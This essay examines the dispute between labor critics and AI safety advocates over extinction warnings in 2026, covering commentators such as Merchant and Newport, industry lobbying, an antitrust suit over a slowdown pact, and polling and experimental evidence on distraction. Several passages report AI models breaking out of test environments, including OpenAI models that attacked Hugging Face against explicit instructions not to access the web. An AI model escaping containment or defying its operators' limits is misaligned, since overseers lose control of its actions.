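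Much of Sanders's case relies on statements by experts and executives. That is sensible for a senator who isn't a computer scientist, but it is unlikely to persuade labor critics who think the executives' warnings are advertising. Merchant told Understanding AI in the spring of 2026 that Sanders's comments on extinction were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". This is one writer's impression, and he didn't say how many people he meant, but he hears from many workers and organizers. Sanders's standing with them comes from decades of campaigning on wages and health care.

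Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes Sanders as an exception on the left in his approach to AI, and points out that people can dislike AI without ignoring it. Belief in both dangers has not always united his supporters and the safety movement at elections. In a March 2026 North Carolina primary, he endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, who had the support of a political committee led by the safety advocate Brad Carson. Foushee narrowly won.

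### Merchant: false, but perhaps useful

In the week after Coxon resigned, people who rarely talked about AI kept asking Merchant whether it was going to kill them. On September 12 he told his readers that it was not. He wrote that AI companies had let their systems hack other companies, given the government automatically generated kill lists, and sold software meant to replace workers, but that AI had done these things because people had "programmed, calibrated, and directed" it. He added in the subtitle that what big technology companies are really doing is bad enough, and that the idea of extinction "may help fuel the movement against it".

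He also explains why Coxon reached the public when similar warnings from executives in 2023 had not. The companies had become much richer, and far more people used their products. The public knew more about how the executives behaved, about other damage from AI, and about data centers. Headlines about AI models going rogue also appeared steadily in 2026.

The polls support the part of this explanation about data centers. According to Fortune (2026), three separate trackers found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, about six months before Coxon's post. By September, at least 71% of people in two polls opposed having one built locally, more than opposed a nuclear plant. So Coxon didn't start the opposition to big technology companies. He may have added to it, but extinction messages did poorly in the Seismic Foundation's test, which is some reason to doubt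 that he did. Checking would require comparing the membership, donations or turnout of labor and data center campaigns before and after September 8.

Distrust of the industry may also limit how much the fear can help. The essayist Solnit (2026) observes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people took Coxon's resignation for a publicity stunt because they deeply distrust everyone in the industry. The people angriest at AI companies, who would be the easiest to recruit, may therefore be the least willing to believe a warning from a former employee.

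Merchant is less convincing when he says that people directed AI to do the damage. Phillips points out that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had explicit instructions not to access the web. OpenAI was responsible for the experiment, as Merchant would insist, but its models did what their operators had forbidden, which is the kind of behavior the safety movement worries about.

Allies don't always need to agree about the danger. In September 2025, hundreds of people in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, went to a planning meeting to oppose a billion-dollar data center. Understanding AI reports that almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, a concern it considers greatly exaggerated, while others wanted to protect the rural landscape. The town paused data center construction for six months, and the developer withdrew. A neighbor who feared superintelligence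 could have joined them without having to explain why.

A national movement has to explain itself in public, which is harder when one partner thinks the other's main claim is false. If a reporter asked whether AI might kill everyone, Merchant would say no and his partner from PauseAI would say yes. If the fear of extinction later faded, people who had joined because of it would leave, and some might ask why the labor critics had welcomed their help without sharing their belief.

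Merchant is open about his views, which does less damage to safety advocates' trust than encouraging the fear while privately rejecting it. But the industry's defenders could quote his subtitle as proof that critics spread a scare they know to be false. His position also conflicts with his complaint about doom marketing. He objects that extinction warnings help AI companies whether or not they are true, yet he is now considering whether they could help the companies' opponents in the same way.

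Some people who fear extinction take a similar attitude toward labor. The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred want a lasting ban on advanced AI, mainly to prevent an existential catastrophe. They propose using the social unrest that rapid automation would cause to mobilize labor movements behind the ban. The job losses would be real, so they aren't asking anyone to believe something false. But a union organizer who read the paper might reasonably wonder whether they wanted to prevent her members' unemployment or were waiting to use it.

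A more honest way to use the warnings is to ask why the companies are still building AI, as Merchant did in a September 13 podcast with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor. A labor critic can ask this without believing that AI could kill everyone. Either the executives believe their own warnings and are gambling with other people's lives, or they don't and are misleading the public. Either is a reason to stop letting them decide whether to build it.

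### Newport: chasing a fantasy can still do harm

The day after Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon, Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, set out three points:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence. Nobody knows how to or whether it is possible, and making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.
2. Their obsession with it still does harm, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way.
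3. The harm is avoidable, because most AI progress doesn't require reckless experiments.

Newport's example is the attack on Hugging Face. Millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems. According to Newport, OpenAI added dangerous features to such agents, removed restrictions, and released many of them into a poorly secured environment because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it considered a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one of them wins a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies continue as they are, but not extinction.

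Newport wants the companies to make useful products and follow ordinary research safety rules. He has concluded that they are too committed to superintelligence to change on their own, so he now calls for intervention, though he doesn't specify a law. He thinks development could continue on the many impressive AI systems that have little to do with language models, including those that drive cars and study proteins.

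A skeptical labor critic has to concede less to accept this argument than the others. She only has to agree that the companies behave recklessly, and by September 2026 they had publicly admitted the break-outs. Phillips and Sanders ask her to believe in the risk of extinction, and Merchant suggests that she benefit from a fear she thinks is baseless.

Newport's first point is the weakest. The historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, writes that the skeptics' central conviction, that AI progress was about to stall, has "completely collapsed". He cites a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solutions to problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. One of Newport's readers similarly pointed out that the best models scored no more than 2% on a difficult reasoning test in early 2026 and had solved it by September. These results don't prove that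 superintelligence is near or that it would be deadly. But Newport dismisses the idea that AI will improve itself as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. An old idea can still be true, and AI now writes most of the leading companies' code.

The same reader also questioned Newport's diagnosis that OpenAI and Anthropic cause harm because their leaders are "weird", since models from Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3 escaped from their test environments too. Newport could extend his explanation to Meta, which also says it is pursuing superintelligence. But the labor critics offer a simpler explanation, that companies under competitive pressure take risks whatever their leaders believe. If the critics are right, more sober executives at the same companies would probably take much the same risks.

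The choice between these explanations affects what an intervention should do. Newport would be satisfied if the companies stopped pursuing superintelligence, tested their systems carefully and sold good tools, but a translator whose employer had used one of those tools to cut her pay would still object. Pause advocates would welcome an end to the pursuit of superintelligence, but they would want governments to enforce it, because they don't expect a company to keep such a promise while its rivals continue.

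## Do extinction warnings profit AI companies?

Many labor critics suspect that AI companies make money by warning about what they are building. If the critics are right, the warnings should increase investment, companies should support the laws the warnings justify, and the people who give the warnings should end up better off.

### Investment

Warnings and investment have grown together. In early September 2025 Anthropic announced it had raised $13 billion, and about two weeks later Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told an Axios conference that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly". On September 12, 2026 he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. Two months later Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

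This timing proves little, because the $13 billion came before the 25% remark and companies whose leaders dismiss the warnings also got rich in the same boom. One example is Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use. Jensen Huang, who runs it, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that October Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

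Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find "no evidence" that the talk caused the rise, a question that critics often confuse with whether the two happened together. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and that this investment sped up development, which made more people worry about extinction.

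They add that an extinction warning may be about a person who uses an ordinary AI system to help design a biological weapon, and doesn't have to describe an all-powerful machine. This argument is less convincing, because a system that can help design a weapon still sounds impressive to a drug company.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so his employer would welcome this conclusion. The paper is a philosophical analysis with no measurements of its own, and a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't show that there was none. Its explanation covers the boom as a whole. Even if ChatGPT caused the boom, frightening remarks could have helped OpenAI or Anthropic take a larger share of the money.

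Researchers could test whether extinction warnings attract investment by showing investors two versions of the same pitch, one with a paragraph about catastrophe, and seeing which attracts more money. They could also look at share prices in the days after Jacob Coxon's post. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares then, so they would have to use the share prices of large shareholders such as Amazon and Microsoft, which also depend on many other things. Swoboda and colleagues cite no study of either kind, and Brian Merchant's argument that the warnings affect investment is based on a timeline.

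The critics have better evidence that companies present a model's danger as proof of its quality. In July 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, Sam Altman went on the comedian Theo Von's podcast and compared the model's makers to the scientists who built the atomic bomb. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic gave selected companies access so they could fix their own systems first.

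Both announcements were excellent publicity, and Anthropic also told businesses that its model could do something they would pay for. Anthropic was describing what a finished product could do to software, and its partners could check this. Coxon's warning was about future systems, so it gives a bank no reason to buy the current one. The argument that warnings help sell AI is therefore much stronger for warnings about hacking than for warnings about extinction.

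### The licensing proposal and SB 1047

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Critics often cite this testimony as proof that the industry wants the rules its warnings justify. But in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would be "disastrous". Since a license is a form of government approval, either he had changed his mind or he had never much wanted licensing.

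Between those two hearings, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect employees who reported dangers. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

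OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic criticized an early version and won some of the changes it wanted. It then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Elon Musk, whose AI company would have had to comply, said California should probably pass the bill. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also supported it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. He also thought it overlooked smaller, specialized models that might prove just as disruptive.

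The opposition of Meta and Andreessen Horowitz is weak evidence about whether warnings are profitable, because neither had built its public image on warning about extinction. OpenAI and Google are better tests because Altman and the head of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. About fifteen months later, both companies opposed a fairly modest bill aimed at preventing catastrophes.

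Critics can explain this. A license might keep small companies out of the market, whereas SB 1047 exempted them and put the whole burden on large developers. A company that wanted protection from competitors would therefore support the license and oppose the bill. This explanation fits OpenAI well, but not Anthropic or Musk, who were willing to accept a law that would have cost their companies money.

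### Leading the Future and its rival

Since 2025 the industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants a single set of national rules that would override state laws. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described the aim of Leading the Future and its allies as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push for them.

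Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Brockman has therefore helped pay for a campaign against state rules, even though OpenAI's chief executive has warned the public about AI.

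Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of it is spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on all the primaries. Bores's defeat was the industry's most expensive victory, but the winner, Micah Lasher,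 had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

Some critics treat a company's opposition to regulation as proof of selfishness and its support as proof that it wants to shut out rivals, so no position a company takes could contradict their theory. To make it testable, they would have to say beforehand which laws they expect a self-interested company to support. Anthropic might gain from a safety law if it already does what the law requires and its competitors don't. But SB 1047 and the RAISE Act put their costs on large developers, including Anthropic. Its support for such laws is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Altman's licensing proposal was, though that support also improves the company's reputation.

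By autumn, the donors had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign money, who thinks the companies underestimated how much people despise data centers. Claypool added that nobody had asked for AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges this broke disclosure rules.

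The industry spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

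If Claypool is right, the companies' own warnings helped make them unpopular, a drawback that the critics rarely consider. The results don't distinguish fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills, but Andrews's nickname for her opponent suggests that data centers hurt the companies' popularity more than the warnings did.

### The campaign against safety advocates

Leading the Future was also active online after Coxon resigned. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X criticizing people who warn about AI. He identified dozens of accounts spreading this criticism and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third criticized METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.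 The arguments had long been in circulation, but the use of each one spiked immediately after September 8.

The most vocal accounts included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, two other political groups that oppose regulation, the technology podcast *All-In*, and the White House. Around the same time, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

Johnston is an advocate himself. He founded the Midas Project, which campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed the group in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. He chose the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so he can't say what share of all criticism comes from the industry. People may also criticize the same viral post in the same week without coordinating. He acknowledges that many safety groups are well funded and that some of the busiest critics have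 no known ties to the industry, including Jim Stewartson, a left-wing commentator who dismisses safety fears as industry hype. Still, the industry's political groups posted under their own names, so their part in the campaign isn't in doubt.

Some of the accounts were using the labor critics' argument, telling followers that the warnings were a trick to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. The doom marketing thesis had become useful to investors who want AI left unregulated. This doesn't make the thesis false, but Andreessen Horowitz would have little reason to fight the warnings if they helped the whole industry. Critics would do better to say which companies gain, since a warning that helps Anthropic's reputation may also lead to laws that hurt an investor in dozens of other AI companies.

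### The slowdown and the antitrust lawsuit

Amodei did ask the government for a favor in his essay. He wanted the leading companies to cooperate on slowing development, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

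On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the subscribers in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. The subscribers say this violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. They want triple damages and a court order, and hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

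Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

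The subscribers don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on whether these public exchanges amount to an illegal agreement.

An agreed slowdown could be profitable. In a race, each company has to spend heavily on its next model or lose customers to a rival. If they all slowed down, they could save much of that money and keep charging for their existing models. This is a more convincing commercial motive than using fear to sell chatbots, and it would apply even if every executive sincerely wanted more time for safety work.

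Officials have noticed that AI companies could profit from an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. "Moat-digging" means building defenses against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

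The companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to work together on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already gives them more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. If he is right, critics can fairly ask what else they want an exemption for.

Trump asked why industry leaders would call for regulation that, if strongly implemented, "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reports. He was exaggerating, but anyone who thinks the warnings are good for business should be able to answer his question.

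### Enjoying the fear and fighting the law

Critics answer that a company can enjoy the attention that a frightening product brings and then pay to stop the laws that frightened voters ask for. OpenAI's record fits this well. Altman proposed a license in 2023, the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and he called government approval disastrous in 2025. Altman need not have lied about the danger, since he could have feared AI and still thought each specific law was bad.

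Critics who give this answer can no longer cite the licensing proposal as proof that the industry wants strict rules. The answer also assumes that fear earns companies more money than they spend containing it. That was plausible in 2023, when the warnings led mostly to voluntary commitments, but much less so by late 2026. On September 23, as technology executives urged the United Nations to act, lawmakers presented the superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders had been promising. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the ban would be permanent and that a new Cabinet-level department would police the industry. The bill has not become law. If it did, the companies would lose the product they are trying to build, and free publicity would not make up for that loss.

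Not everyone who gives the warnings has gained from them, either. Amodei's shares have become very valuable, but so have the shares of people who never warned anyone. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to criticize AI companies freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Researchers who give warnings but stay at their companies, as Evan Hubinger has, keep their salaries and give up less.

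The harshest version of the thesis, that executives don't believe their own warnings, has little support. Even the subscribers suing them didn't allege it. The claim that extinction warnings serve the industry regardless of what anyone believes became harder to defend in 2026, when the industry started paying to discredit the warnings.

The version of the claim that holds up is that people give sincere warnings and companies use them when it suits them. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* suggests that people who reached their conclusions in good faith are "being exploited by others with different intentions". This account fits OpenAI in 2023, when a frightening remark brought news coverage and no binding law, better than it fits either company in late 2026.

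## Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Extinction warnings could hurt workers even if they do AI companies more harm than good. A senator who spends the year on superintelligence may never get to warehouse surveillance, and a foundation can't spend the same money on alignment research and on studying layoffs. Critics call this distraction, and several made the argument in June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial from that month in which Nature's editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

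Industry has used the argument too. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention.

### What would count as distraction

Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing today. Its premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, lets their companies steer the public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

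Swoboda and colleagues reply that extra investment could fund work on both present and future problems. They also point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. This second reply is weaker, because a journalist or senator may still call a chief executive before any of the other signatories.

Critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms also have to show that those harms would have received more attention, money or legislation without the warnings. Newspapers, foundations and legislatures may have neglected present harms long before anyone warned them about extinction. The answer could be different for each of the three. People can worry about two things at once. Money given to one cause can't also go to another, but new donors can increase the total. Legislatures have limited time, but they can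 pass two AI bills in one session.

Safety researchers and their critics disagree about how far one side's gain is the other's loss. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes critics' complaint that the safety movement is better organized, recruits more college students and gets sympathetic people into influential jobs. Some safety researchers deny that they have more resources than their critics.

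### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

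The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about harms AI is causing now, and a third about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

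Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each one. They realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and seriousness separately. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time:

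| Question about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Is AI capable of causing them? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
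| How likely are they within ten years? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious would they be? | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious would they be? | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the P values upward.

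Only one of the seven changes is negative. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would be less serious, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Critics would expect this if losing a job looks minor beside the end of the world. But the third, larger experiment didn't replicate the result. Its published P value implies that the true change there is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That range excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment, but a small fall remains possible.

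However, participants read only five headlines, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The critics worry about a reader who gets a story about extinction instead of one about layoffs, but the comparison group in these experiments read nothing. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also measured rankings and support for a petition, which are closer to real choices, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Their "immediate risks" combine bias and misinformation with job loss, so the results provide little evidence about pay cuts or surveillance at work.

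Some safety advocates treat the question as settled. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The essay rightly notes that Hoes had no obvious wish to help the safety movement, since she dismissed extinction fears as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

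A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still calls the question contested. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since the experiments are about readers' opinions and their argument is about institutions.

### What Americans feared in the fall of 2026

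Americans heard many more extinction warnings in 2026, when AI models broke out of their test environments and Jacob Coxon resigned. If such warnings push out other worries, concern about everyday harm should have fallen.

Concern about extinction did not crowd out concern about present harms in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026. The poll found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same share as in March. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

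Fears about jobs and extinction have mostly risen together. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. YouGov's 2025 surveys were an exception, with fewer people expecting job cuts in their own industry. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of people concerned about extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

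In late September, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These totals don't show how many people hold both concerns, but at least about 60% must have given both answers, since about 20% didn't give the first and about 20% didn't give the second.

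Wanting AI under human control is a milder position than fearing extinction. Combining Quinnipiac's 73% in September with its 70% in March gives a rougher estimate of how many Americans have fears about both extinction and jobs. If both figures still held in September, at least 43% did. So the labor critics and the safety movement are appealing to many of the same people.

Fear of extinction also seldom makes AI a top issue for voters. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Among those who expected extinction, only about one in 13 did, hardly more than among voters in general. This agrees with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about extinction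 were the least effective at moving people to act. A fear that so few people act on is unlikely to be drawing attention away from workers, though the poll came three months before Coxon's post.

The evidence on individual concern therefore goes against the distraction argument. News coverage is harder to judge, because space is limited and none of these polls measure it. Coxon's post took some of Brian Merchant's time, but it also gave him a wider audience, and he used the occasion to write about present harms.

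### Papers and research money

Two large studies of the research literature bear on the claim about resources, but both counted papers rather than money. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, the academic field that studies bias, accountability and other present harms. Labor critics draw on AI ethics research, although many aren't academics.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They selected papers by keyword, used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

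This even split is some evidence that safety research has not crowded out ethics research. However, two of the twelve conferences specialize in ethics and fairness, which raises the ethics total, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety field.

Roytburg and Miller mainly studied who works with whom, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. They could connect only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers to each other through chains of co-authors in five steps or fewer. When they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was 21.5%.

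They also warn that the links between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. That is only slightly above the 52.9% found with shuffled labels, and a few prolific people hold together most networks of this kind. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so the divide is real but less complete than the 83.1% suggests.

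The divide looks deeper in the text of the papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories. They had a language model score how much each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, then checked some of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to bridge the fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, though attacks were rare in both.

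Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other field, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A researcher who writes about why a robot fails in unfamiliar surroundings may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination.

The fields nevertheless work on several of the same problems:

- Researchers in both want to understand how an AI system reaches its outputs, whether to contest an unfair decision or to catch a dangerous plan.
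- Both distrust many of the tests that developers use, because the tests often don't measure what they claim to.
- Both study how systems learn human values, and some ethics researchers ask whose values those are.
- Both worry about weak regulation, poor information about training data, and people who misuse AI on purpose.

Papers from both fields also largely agree that competition between developers undermines precautions, an argument that pause advocates and labor critics make too. The two fields overlap least on labor. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers discuss labor conditions much more than safety papers do, and that almost all discussion of software that manages workers is in ethics papers. If a funder or a promising student moved from ethics to safety, safety research would be unlikely to replace the lost work on these subjects.

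Neither study can show how often that happens. Two fields can ignore each other and both grow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave funding as an open question but suggest it may be a main cause of the hostility. Much of the early safety money came from effective altruists, who might not have funded research on wages anyway, so their money may have taken little from other fields.

Public budgets are a better place to look for crowding out. When Britain's AI Security Institute shifted its focus toward security, its staff had less time for ethical concerns. It isn't clear that extinction warnings caused this shift, because governments have their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks. The distraction argument remains plausible but unproven for research money. Testing it would require tracking individual funders over several years to see whether grants for work on present harms fell as safety grants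 rose.

### Lawmaking

The critics' best political example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which concentrated on the most advanced models. Shortly before it, more than 100 organizations, including the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, complained in an open letter that the summit marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. A two-day meeting with a short guest list can cover only a few subjects, and the government chose the ones that concerned the safety movement.

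The US Senate spent much less time on extinction. Between September and December 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer hosted nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. One covered doomsday scenarios, one covered the workforce, and four more dealt mainly with present harms: high-risk uses of AI, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The other three were an opening session that included company heads and union leaders, a meeting on innovation, and one on national security.

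Time on the agenda is only a rough measure of influence. In a May 2024 policy roadmap, Schumer and three other senators called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI innovation outside defense. This suggests that if anything pushed workers' concerns aside in the Senate, it was more likely the hope of economic growth than the fear of extinction.

In some state legislatures, AI safety bills have passed while labor bills failed, and the reverse has also happened. Alex Hanna cited California's SB 1047 as a safety bill that left no room for others. Yet in the same month that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he signed two laws on digital replicas of performers that the actors' union had supported. One of them voids vague contract terms that would let a studio replace an actor's work with a digital copy.

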